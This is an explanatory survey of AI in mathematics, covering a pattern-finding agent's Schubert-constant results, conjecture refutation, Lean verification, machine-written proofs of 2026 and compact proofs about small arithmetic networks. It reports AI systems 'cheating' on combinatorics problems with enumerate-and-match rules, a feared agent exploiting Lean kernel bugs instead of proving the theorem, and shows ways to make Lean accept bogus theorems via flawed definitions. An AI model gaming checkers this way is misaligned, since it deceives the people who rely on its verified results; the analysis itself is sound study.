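A flag in the plane is a point together with a line through it. In more dimensions, it is a longer chain of spaces, each inside the next. A Schubert structure constant counts the flags that satisfy three sets of conditions, described by permutations u, v and w. Suppose the flag's point must lie on two given lines, so it has to be their intersection. If the flag's line must also pass through another given point, exactly one flag meets the conditions and the constant is 1. If instead the flag's point must also lie on a third line in general position, no flag does and the constant is 0.

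A projection test keeps only some of the dimensions. In the second example, one can ignore the flag's line and ask whether any point lies on all three given lines. None does, so the constant must be 0. But a test can miss a zero, because conditions that are impossible together may become possible when some are ignored.

A transformer trained on about 1.27 million triples of permutations first led the agent to a known rule about descents, the places where the next entry of a permutation is smaller. The constant can be positive only if every descent of w is also a descent of u or v. The agent then concentrated on hard negatives, triples whose constant is zero even though they pass the known conditions. Among these, it looked for zeros that no projection test could detect if it dropped even one of the dimensions given by the descents of u and v.

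It kept finding zeros that needed more dimensions, first five, then six, then seven. The developers had to tell it to look for a construction that works at every size. It then proved that for every n ≥ 5 there is a zero that needs all n − 3 of its relevant dimensions, so no test that keeps a fixed number of dimensions can detect every zero.

For n = 6, the example is u = 215346, v = 135264 and w = 256134, with relevant dimensions 1, 3 and 5. The next example is formed by putting 1 in front of u and raising all its old entries by one, then putting 2 in front of both v and w and raising every old entry except the 1 by one. This gives 1326457, 2146375 and 2367145, with relevant dimensions 1, 2, 4 and 6. At each later step, whichever of the first two permutations starts with 1 gets a 2 in front, and the other gets a 1.

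The proof uses Kevin Purbhoo's criterion, by which a set of conditions has a solution exactly when the columns of a certain matrix are independent. Each extension adds an invertible block, which preserves the zero and settles every test that keeps the new dimension. Dropping only the new dimension deletes two columns. The full matrix has a single dependence among its columns, so the proof must show that this dependence involves the deleted ones. It does so by showing that one expression is not identically zero, since substituting particular integers gives −191797/254.

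### Did the small models help?

The developers compared PatternMiner with agents that worked without small models, using GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol with 15 minutes each per problem. These agents produced 66 claims, and reviewing agents accepted the arguments for 53 of them, but these were often formulas for special cases. PatternMiner's results tended to be more general, but it also had many more sessions and some human guidance. *PatternMiner* acknowledges that the comparison was not fair.

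In a closer comparison, two agents had the same data, tools and one hour to search for the hard Schubert zeros, but only one was told to train a small model. Both succeeded for n = 7, 8 and 9. The agent with the small model needed 78, 784 and 2,953 queries, while the other needed 438, 7,112 and 18,591. The difference is large, but each agent ran only once, and the developers chose to compare query counts after seeing interim progress.

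Another experiment tested whether information about a model's internals, in addition to its predictions, helps an agent find a rule. A transformer had learned to choose which neighbouring values to swap in a permutation so that a Schubert constant stays positive. Two agents saw its predictions and tried to write a mathematical rule for the same choice. One also saw how the predictions changed when the developers swapped the output of each attention head between paired examples. That agent's rule worked on both examples in 214 of 249 unseen pairs, compared with 174 for the other agent's rule.

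This is encouraging but weak evidence. Each condition again had only one session, so chance could explain much of the gap. The better rule also added descent cycling, an established technique for Schubert constants, which data on attention heads seems unlikely to have suggested.

Activation patching indicated that the transformer relied partly on the positions of values outside the pairs it was choosing between. This agrees with the agent's proof that some inputs match on every statistic in a specified list about those pairs but have no correct answer in common. The transformer answered two such inputs correctly, so it must have used information outside the list, although the proof doesn't identify that information.

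A comparison of sparse autoencoder features with random projections was less encouraging. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a network's activations as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once, in the hope that each stands for one concept. Random projections are weighted sums of the activations with random weights. The developers took 1,024 of each from a Schubert model and measured how well the best of each kind separated zero constants from nonzero ones. Their measure, AUC, is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen zero constant above a randomly chosen nonzero one. The best autoencoder feature scored 0.9854 and the best random projection 0.9855.

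A high score was therefore no evidence that the autoencoder had isolated a concept. The model was trained to predict zeros, so information about them was probably spread widely through its activations. Both methods used the trained model, so the result does not show that training was unnecessary. It also does not show whether autoencoder features are easier to interpret, or better at separating concepts that the model was not trained to predict.

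In a later check, the developers searched 37 hand-chosen features without using any model predictions and recovered the descent condition and a second known condition. They had developed those features during the earlier work with models, so this search was not independent of prior work either.

They also list three common failures. The agent collected ever larger examples without generalizing, as in the projection search. It misapplied published theorems because it missed conditions stated elsewhere in the paper. Some interpretations only confirmed known facts or were too complicated to state as a conjecture. In one case, the agent trained a classifier whose answer changed when u and v were swapped, although the constant itself stays the same.

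### Counterexamples before proof

Nobody has measured how often a pattern read from a trained model becomes a theorem. The five case studies don't give a rate, because the agents chose their own questions and often changed them. Conjectures from other sources give some idea of what to expect. In *MECA*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents construct 100 conjectures, mostly from published papers, and gave each to an automated prover for up to five hours. The prover proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved.

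Mathematicians' own conjectures can fare worse. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) sampled 200 conjectures from recent papers and gave them to OpenAI's models, which produced 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A second copy of the model accepted 84 per cent of these results. Some counterexamples, such as a single-vertex graph that the conjecture was presumably meant to exclude, only exploited loose wording. Even those are useful, because they show that the statement needs repair before anyone tries to prove it.

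*GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) points out that refutation suits automation because one counterexample is enough, while a proof has to cover every case. Pastorek's *AutoGraphForge* (2026) shows how many false candidates a search can remove before anyone attempts a proof. The program fits inequalities to a table of graphs and tests them on about 348,000 others. In one pass it refuted 1,249 of 3,959 candidates. Stored and randomly generated graphs provided the counterexamples for all but six of these refutations, so the more elaborate search algorithms contributed little.

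Pastorek then added the counterexamples to the table and repeated the process until a round produced no new ones. He did this in five separate runs covering different quantities. When he pooled the results, graphs from one run refuted 1,413 of the 8,281 conjectures that had survived in another. Whether a conjecture survived evidently depended a good deal on which graphs the program had tried. Removing duplicates left 6,522 conjectures, but 49 of the 100 he inspected were already known.

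A counterexample can also point towards a proof. In PatternMiner's work on immanants, the quantity studied was a known nonnegative part plus a correction. The agent tried to show that the correction was nonnegative too, but found a case where one of its coefficients was −1. It then found that the known part was at least 1 wherever this happened, so the total could not be negative. Proving that this always holds settled the first new case and led to the general theorem.

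In *AI Discovery in Combinatorics*, Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues (2026) tested AI systems on 29 open problems that ask for simple rules about objects such as Dyck paths. GPT-6 Astra, with two hours per problem, produced no acceptable solution. OpenAI's internal models proposed solutions to 21, and Cainelli and colleagues judged 10 of them genuine. Three of the 10 were counterexamples to positivity conjectures, each with a negative coefficient beyond the range the benchmark tested.

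At least four of the other proposals relied on what Cainelli and colleagues call cheating. The researchers illustrate this with a simpler problem, finding a rule that exchanges the length of a Dyck path's first run of up-steps with the length of its last run of down-steps. Reading the path backward and swapping up-steps and down-steps does this, and makes it obvious why the two lengths are interchangeable. A cheating program lists all the paths with lengths a and b and all those with lengths b and a, then matches the two lists in order. Both rules are correct for every n, and a proof assistant could certify either one, but the second doesn't show why the two lists are equally long. Cainelli and colleagues found no formal criterion that separates the two kinds of rule, so they leave the final decision to expert mathematicians.

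## Machine-written proofs checked in Lean

During 2026, AI systems began to write complete proofs of major theorems and, in many cases, the Lean code that certifies them. In the work on knots and permutations, by contrast, people had to turn a model's hint into a statement and then prove it. Lean checks a proof the same way whether or not any expert finds the argument familiar, but a person still has to read the statement being proved.

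### What a Lean check covers

Lean expands a proof into a proof term, a full record of every inference, which Lean's core, the kernel, then checks. In *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this design as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proof terms.

Two loopholes are easy to close. The first is the placeholder "sorry", which marks an unfinished proof. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces it with a theorem that 2 = 2, but Lean would also accept it, with a warning, in place of a proof that 2 = 3. The second is an added axiom, since anyone can declare the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one step.

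Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. It exposes both tricks, because Lean treats "sorry" as an axiom. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, and one is a form of the axiom of choice. Any other axiom in the list needs an explanation. When OpenAI released ten results with Lean certificates in August 2026, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reported that the main files had no "sorry", declared only the three standard axioms, and avoided a shortcut that trusts compiled code to do a calculation without the kernel checking it.

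A theorem that passes these tests follows from the definitions in the file and the listed axioms. The tests do not show that the definitions mean what their names suggest.

### A one-line proof of the twin prime conjecture

The twin prime conjecture says that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, such as 11 and 17. This Lean code appears to prove it:

```
def InfinitelyMany (P : ℕ → Prop) : Prop :=
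  ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > N → P p

theorem twin_primes :
    InfinitelyMany (fun p => p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime) :=
  fun N => ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero N)⟩
```

The mistake is in the definition, though the theorem statement looks right. The definition should say that for every N there is a p that is greater than N *and* has the property P, but it uses an arrow, which means "if … then", instead of "and". For any N, the proof chooses p = 0. Since 0 is never greater than N, the statement "if 0 > N, then 0 is a twin prime" is automatically true. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the theorem does follow from the definition. The same definition would also let someone prove that infinitely many numbers are less than 5, and trying to prove an absurd statement like that is a good way to catch such errors.

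*A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an even shorter example. One line redefines addition of natural numbers as multiplication, and the next proves that 1 + 0 = 0, which is now true because 1 × 0 = 0. The file passed the official tools that Rute tried, and Lean still displayed the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. So a reader has to check the definitions behind the symbols too.

A mistake that makes a theorem false is less dangerous than one that makes it too easy to prove, because it will stop the proof and probably come to light. Xena shows a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that says aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody can prove it.

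### Statements that run to thousands of lines

An experienced Lean user can usually read a statement quickly if it relies on Mathlib, the community's main library, whose definitions people have checked. Some statements need much more than Mathlib contains. By Xena's count, just stating one formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines of new code.

The classification of finite simple groups is a harder case. It lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 exceptional ones called the sporadic groups. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof. The meaning of its main theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. In Xena's view, the best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system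 proved the theorem. This is fairly good evidence against an omission, because the theorem would be false if a group were missing from the list. It is weaker evidence against a definition that is too broad, because the theorem would still be true and would be easier to prove.

Mathematicians have also disputed whether a formal proof matches the paper it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI released a proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that such a Lean check does not guarantee that the natural-language proof is correct. If the formal statement is the intended one, the theorem is still proved even when the written argument has a gap, but the gap matters because people learn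 from the written argument. If the formal statement is wrong, Lean has checked a proof of a different theorem.

Bill Gasarch also expects wrongly coded theorems to cause more trouble than bugs in Lean (the Computational Complexity blog's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026)).

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition has at most three variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". With n variables, there are 2ⁿ choices to try. Faster algorithms are known, but they still take about 2^(cn) steps for some constant c below 1.

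In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which says that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. By assuming ETH, computer scientists have derived hundreds of results about how hard other problems are.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the hypothesis is false, and Anthropic then released its own. Both give an algorithm whose running time is

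2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

It works for conditions with any fixed number of variables, and it counts the solutions as well as deciding whether one exists. This refutes the hypothesis because the ratio of the exponent to n, log log n / √log n, shrinks towards 0 as n grows, so it eventually falls below any positive constant c. The ratio shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and the hidden constant set to 1, it is 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.13 when n is 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

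*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) explains why the algorithm is slow. Each level of its recursion cuts the exponent per bit by a constant factor but squares the number of nodes in the graph. Each further saving of the same kind therefore needs a problem roughly the square of the previous size. By the paper's estimate, no algorithm of this type improves on the best known methods for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

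According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the Lean proof that OpenAI published with its paper establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper does. That bound is enough to refute the hypothesis, but only the written argument supports the paper's exact running time.

The formal statement needs careful reading, because a theorem about all algorithms must define an algorithm and a step. Theorists have known since the 1970s that a machine able to add, multiply and divide whole numbers of any size in a single step can solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, by encoding the whole search in a few enormous numbers. A definition that accidentally allowed such steps would make it easy to "refute" the hypothesis.

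OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo, Paturi and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams to verify and study the proof. Two days after the announcement, Lance Fortnow, Gasarch's co-author on the blog, had not checked the proof but thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was false. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon strengthened the case by each posting a simpler proof with a weaker bound. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an elementary, self-contained 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to explore definitions and candidate constructions, but they say the main ideas were their own.

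The refutation left open which results built on ETH survive. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, found that most of them need only small changes, although a *WIRED* headline called decades of research "irrelevant". They went back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt had proposed in 1990. Its 3-SAT form is that for every ε > 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because n · log log n / √log n grows faster than n^(1−ε) for every ε > 0.

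Under ETH, for example, no algorithm can decide in 2^(o(n)) steps whether three colours are enough for a network of n points, where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. Under the older hypothesis, no algorithm can do it in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. This limit is slightly weaker, but it has the same implications for most purposes. The algorithm also gives no new results for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

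A proof from outside the field showed that an assumption specialists had relied on for 27 years was false, but it took specialists to work out a replacement.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts as the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to all complex numbers s except 1. Its zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from its expected value. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part ½.

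On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. According to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Alpöge released it as a Lean formalization, reportedly about 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note instead of a conventional paper.

A reader would need years to go through 17 million lines, but the statement of the Riemann hypothesis takes only a few, and Mathlib has contained it since long before this proof. It says that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The statement excludes 1 because Lean gives every function a value everywhere, even where mathematicians leave it undefined. Readers who find this statement at the end of a proof can rely on its definitions because people had checked them without any particular proof in view.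 The Riemann hypothesis, although the more famous open problem, is therefore much easier to certify than the classification of finite simple groups.

The kernel was a greater worry. For years people had found very few serious bugs in it, but in 2026 AI agents became good at finding them, and Lean's developers published two reports on such bugs in August. Some people feared that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the proof it was asked for. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen an agent do this unless told to, but thought Lean needed a checker that had itself been proved correct.

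Breitner had just created a verified proof checker called con-leche when the Riemann proof appeared, and mathematicians rushing to check the proof used it. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote both the program and its correctness proof under Breitner's close supervision. The correctness proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in ordinary set theory. If set theory is consistent, a bug in con-leche's own code cannot make it accept a proof of a false statement.

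Con-leche's users must still trust the official Lean kernel, which checked con-leche's correctness proof, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program. Either could have bugs. To reduce the risk from compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. Compiler bugs would then let a false theorem pass both versions only if the two compilers had matching faults.

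The August bugs give some support to Tymoczko's point that trust in a computer proof depends on evidence about the program. But that evidence concerns a few programs that anyone can inspect and that check every theorem the same way, so it does not get weaker when a proof contains strange ideas.

### The 722 manuscripts

Most machine-written proofs of 2026 had weaker support than the Riemann proof. OpenAI's 6 October release, which included the proof of combinatorial invariance, consisted of 722 manuscripts on 372 families of related results. The internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems.

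Fewer than half of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main result, and Xena suspects that OpenAI published while some of the formalization was unfinished.

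Running the check can also be difficult. Anthropic's formalization of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to compile them, and would not vouch for the result until Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. In mid-November nobody had yet run all the necessary tests on many of the October papers, though Xena's author saw no reason to expect failures.

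Within days OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and Liu reports that it revised fourteen more. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. Lean's kernel catches this kind of error, which a tired reader can miss. Liu and collaborators later checked 11 of the preprints with an agent in which one part proposes possible errors and another tests them. They found mistakes in all 11.

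A collection like this may contain useful ideas even where a main theorem fails. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the 372 families for new devices, such as lemmas, constructions and ways of organizing a proof. For each family, an AI reader picked up to three candidates, traced their role in the argument and compared them with earlier work. Xie graded each one as new, a new combination of known parts, incremental or unclear.

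Several devices received the top grade. In one family, the model proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes only about n^2.25 steps. The proof bounds a set of abstract quantities that together determine the best possible speed, but it gives no procedure for doing the multiplication. More often, the model applied an existing theorem in a field where nobody had used it before. In some papers, it rediscovered known ideas without citing them.

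The grades are provisional. Xie chose the most prominent problems, did not run the Lean code, and for some entries compared a technique with the literature without searching it afresh. Xie also found no new theory on the scale of Peter Scholze's perfectoid spaces, which have reshaped parts of number theory.

Reuse is a better test of a device than a grade. One of the October papers concerns circuits made of three layers of AND and OR gates, and shows that a certain function needs a very large number of gates. Xie took a lemma from that proof, combined it with standard methods and reports a bound for every fixed number of layers D ≥ 3. Such a circuit needs at least

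2^(Ω((n · log n / log log n)^(1/(D−1))))

gates, where n is the number of inputs and Ω hides a constant factor that depends on D. The three-layer theorem alone would not have given this result. Someone had to look inside the proof.

### Truth, understanding and fruitful concepts

William Thurston, whose work on hyperbolic geometry underlies the knot measurements described earlier, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the job of mathematicians is mainly to help people understand mathematics, rather than to produce theorems. He thought that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem was controversial because it gave people little help in understanding why the theorem was true, and that doubts about its correctness had little to do with the controversy.

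Thurston also offered a warning from his early career, when he rapidly proved a series of strong theorems about foliations (ways of slicing a space into layers). Within a few years, people were leaving the subject because they had heard he was "cleaning it out" and his papers did little to share the thinking behind them. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his methods, and that field grew.

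The philosopher Jamie Tappenden has written about a related question, how mathematicians can tell a natural concept from an artificial one. One example is the Legendre symbol, introduced in 1798. For an odd prime p, it assigns 0 to multiples of p. It assigns any other number 1 if that number leaves the same remainder as some square when divided by p, and −1 if it does not. Modulo 7 the nonzero squares are 1, 2 and 4, so 2 gets 1 and 3 gets −1. The value of this definition, which could pass for mere bookkeeping, became clear only later, when mathematicians found that the symbol was the simplest case of a large family of symbols with the same kind of laws. Tappenden holds that a judgement that a concept is natural can be correct or mistaken, and that the concept's record in later work is the main evidence.

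One member of the family appears in the October release, in the model's proof that the zeta function and its relatives have no zeros with real part above 7/8. The proof uses sextic residue symbols, which do for sixth powers what Legendre's symbol does for squares. Lean's kernel would also accept a proof that used an arbitrary function instead, as long as the steps were valid, because it has no way to rank definitions.

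There is still a strong case that a certificate is enough. Mathematicians constantly use theorems whose proofs they have never read, and trust the colleagues who checked them. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", which Lean relieves by reducing the need for repeated manual checking. Duede and Davey's argument about opaque provers, described earlier, also supports this view, because on their account a transparently checked theorem counts as known. Mathematicians can cite such a theorem and build on it straight away.

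That seems right about knowledge of the theorem, but mathematicians in 2026 have behaved as if they wanted something more. The clearest example concerns Landau–Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros, very close to 1, of functions related to zeta. Number theorists had spent decades trying to rule them out. The October release contained a proof that they do not exist, but it also contained the stronger theorem about real parts above 7/8, which immediately implies the same result, so nobody needed both proofs to be sure of it.

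Even so, mathematicians competed to simplify the separate proof, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November. Ben Green of the University of Oxford found a version that Terence Tao called "particularly elegant". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, shortened it to three pages by looking for more elementary tools. Andrew Granville, who had worked on the problem for decades, found the proof in some ways more emotional than the stronger theorem.

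OpenAI itself has moved towards this view. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published with the ETH refutation, calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data", and the company asked outside experts to organize groups to understand them.

People are doing this work with help from AI models. Green reached the elegant version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and claims no human originality for it. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another version, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. Kerr asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details and goes back with questions when stuck. If this works as well as talking to a human author, people may soon understand a proof that nobody understands today, and the objection to bare certificates becomes somewhat weaker.

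Thurston's other worry, that people would leave a field, is harder to assess so soon. The race to simplify shows that people were still working on Landau–Siegel zeros in the first month. However, a report by 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard suggests that departments might let job candidates leave future plans out of their research statements, because the way people do research is changing so quickly.

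## Small arithmetic networks: proofs about the network itself

The theorems so far have been about knots, permutations, curves and other mathematical objects, not about what a network computes. But a trained network is a mathematical object too, because its adjustable numbers stay fixed once training ends. That makes "this network gives the right answer on at least 95 per cent of inputs" an exact statement that someone could prove. Researchers have proved such statements for small networks trained on arithmetic, where the right answer has an exact definition, and have used the proofs to judge rival explanations of how the networks work.

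### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that adds two numbers a and b modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs it became almost perfect on the rest too, a delayed jump called grokking.

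Nanda and colleagues found that the network places numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. For a general modulus p, the procedure is:

1. Turn a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), the coordinates of a point on a circle, and do the same for b. The whole number k sets how many times the point goes round the circle as a runs from 0 to p.
2. Combine these coordinates into the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/p, using identities such as cos(u + v) = cos u · cos v − sin u · sin v.
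3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), and add up the scores for several values of k.

The cosine reaches 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the correct remainder. With p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, the sum is 8, which leaves remainder 1:

| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

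With p = 113, a single value of k separates the answers poorly, because the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.998 and the correct answer gets 1. The trained network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6, since no wrong answer fits all five waves at once.

Strong evidence supports this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with that sum reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

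*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a very different kind of network, one that generates an image of the answer. However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews experiments in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms for this task.

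### A dispute about multiplying permutations

The numbers modulo 113 form a group under addition, meaning a set with a rule for combining any two elements and a way to undo each of them. Another example is the symmetric group S₅, which consists of the 120 permutations of five objects, combined by doing one after the other.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks to combine elements of several groups and proposed one algorithm for all of them. It uses a representation ρ, which assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. In their account, the network turns the inputs a and b into matrices, multiplies them, and gives each answer c the score

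tr(ρ(a)·ρ(b)·ρ(c)⁻¹)

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. It is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the circle algorithm is a special case. In their main network for S₅, the traces of two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. They did not work out how the network's units multiply the matrices. This is a gap because a unit can only add up its inputs and replace a negative total with 0 (an operation called ReLU).

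In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied the same task and described a process of elimination instead. In their account, each unit is tied to a coset, a set of permutations that is a shifted copy of a smaller group inside S₅. One such coset contains all the permutations that send object 2 to position 4. A unit is inactive when the correct answer belongs to its coset. Otherwise it becomes active and raises the score of every permutation outside the coset. Every active unit therefore raises the score of the correct answer, and with enough units, every wrong answer misses at least one of these increases.

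*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses this dispute to show why the field needs criteria for choosing between explanations. Both accounts looked valid, but they proposed mechanisms that were inconsistent with each other.

Stander and colleagues had tested theirs by intervening on the network and seeing how it performed. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Since 53 is prime, this group contains no smaller group except the trivial one, so these networks cannot be using cosets in this way. The results were much the same:

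| Intervention | Accuracy, S₅ | Accuracy, addition modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the encodings of the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one encoding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |

The interventions could have counted against the coset account, but passing them was weak evidence for it. Wu and colleagues turned to proofs for a better test.

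### Compact proofs

If a network has finitely many possible inputs, running it on every one and recording the results proves how accurate it is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a network makes a shorter proof possible.

For their main task, they trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The task has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Each transformer had about 8,300 parameters and began training from a different random starting point. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

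The network's attention weight on a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, and the network copies the number with the most weight. For the input 10, 50, 52, 20, the weight on 52 is about 12 times the weight on 50, so the output is 52.

Each proof has two parts. One is a program, the verifier, which reads the network's parameters and computes a number b. The other is an ordinary mathematical argument that b never exceeds the true accuracy, for any network with this architecture. Running the verifier on a particular network then proves that

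(fraction of inputs answered correctly) ≥ b

Where the explanation leaves something open, the verifier assumes the worst case. A bad explanation can therefore lead to a low b, but not to a false one. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations the verifier performs. They tried 102 strategies, including these:

| Strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
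|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid checking every set of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Also simplify the attention calculation | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Simplify it further, without multiplying out the error | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The 95.3 per cent strategy relies on the fact that attention takes weighted averages. If the network is right on every sequence built from an input's largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers, it is also right on the input itself. The verifier therefore has far fewer cases to check, and running every input would take about four million times as much computation as the proof. The difference grows with input length. For lists of twenty numbers, running every input would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while this strategy guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4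 per cent in under two minutes.

To go below 2²⁵ operations, the verifier has to take the worst case of different parts of the calculation separately, which can make the result far too pessimistic. Suppose one part of a score varies between −10 and 10, and another part always cancels it exactly. The total is always 0, but adding the two worst cases gives −20. A verifier can avoid most of this error by first separating out what the parts have in common. One method of this kind raised the guarantee from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent with about the same amount of computation.

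The strategies that need less computation also show that a more faithful explanation tends to give a tighter bound. If attention depends only on how large a number is, the 64 × 64 table of attention scores should be close to a simple table in which every row is a multiple of the same row. In the trained networks, this simple part was on average 620 times as large as the next component, but the ratio varied from network to network. Networks with a higher ratio, which match the explanation more closely, tended to get tighter bounds from the same strategy. In the clearest case, the ratio accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the bound.

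Across different strategies, however, the proofs that use the most understanding have the worst bounds, because they are also the shortest and leave out the most detail. A fair comparison between explanations therefore has to use proofs of roughly the same length.

The proofs also leave a technical gap because they apply to exact real numbers, while computers round. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods can bound the difference, but they did not do so.

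### What the proofs decided about permutations

Wu and colleagues first looked for structure that both earlier accounts had missed. They focus on a representation of S₅ that acts on four-dimensional space. This space contains five evenly spaced vectors that every permutation only rearranges. For S₄, the corresponding vectors are the corners of a tetrahedron. They call such a collection a ρ-set. They found that each unit corresponds to an ordered pair of vectors from the set, so a complete circuit for the five vectors needs at least 25 units.

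This fills the gap in the matrix account. For inputs a and b and a candidate answer c, let r = a⁻¹cb⁻¹. This permutation leaves everything in place exactly when c = ab. For the five-vector set, the circuit's formula simplifies to

score(c) = constant − Σ max(0, h_{r(j)} − h_j)

The sum runs over the five positions j, and h₁ to h₅ are learned numbers that can be thought of as heights. Each object that r moves to a higher position adds a penalty equal to the difference in height. If the heights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, exchanging the first two positions gives a penalty of 1, and leaving everything in place gives none. As long as the heights are all different, any r that doesn't leave everything in place moves at least one object up. Only the correct answer therefore has no penalty, so the network always outputs it. The units only need to add and apply ReLU.

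The verifier uses this explanation in four steps:

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
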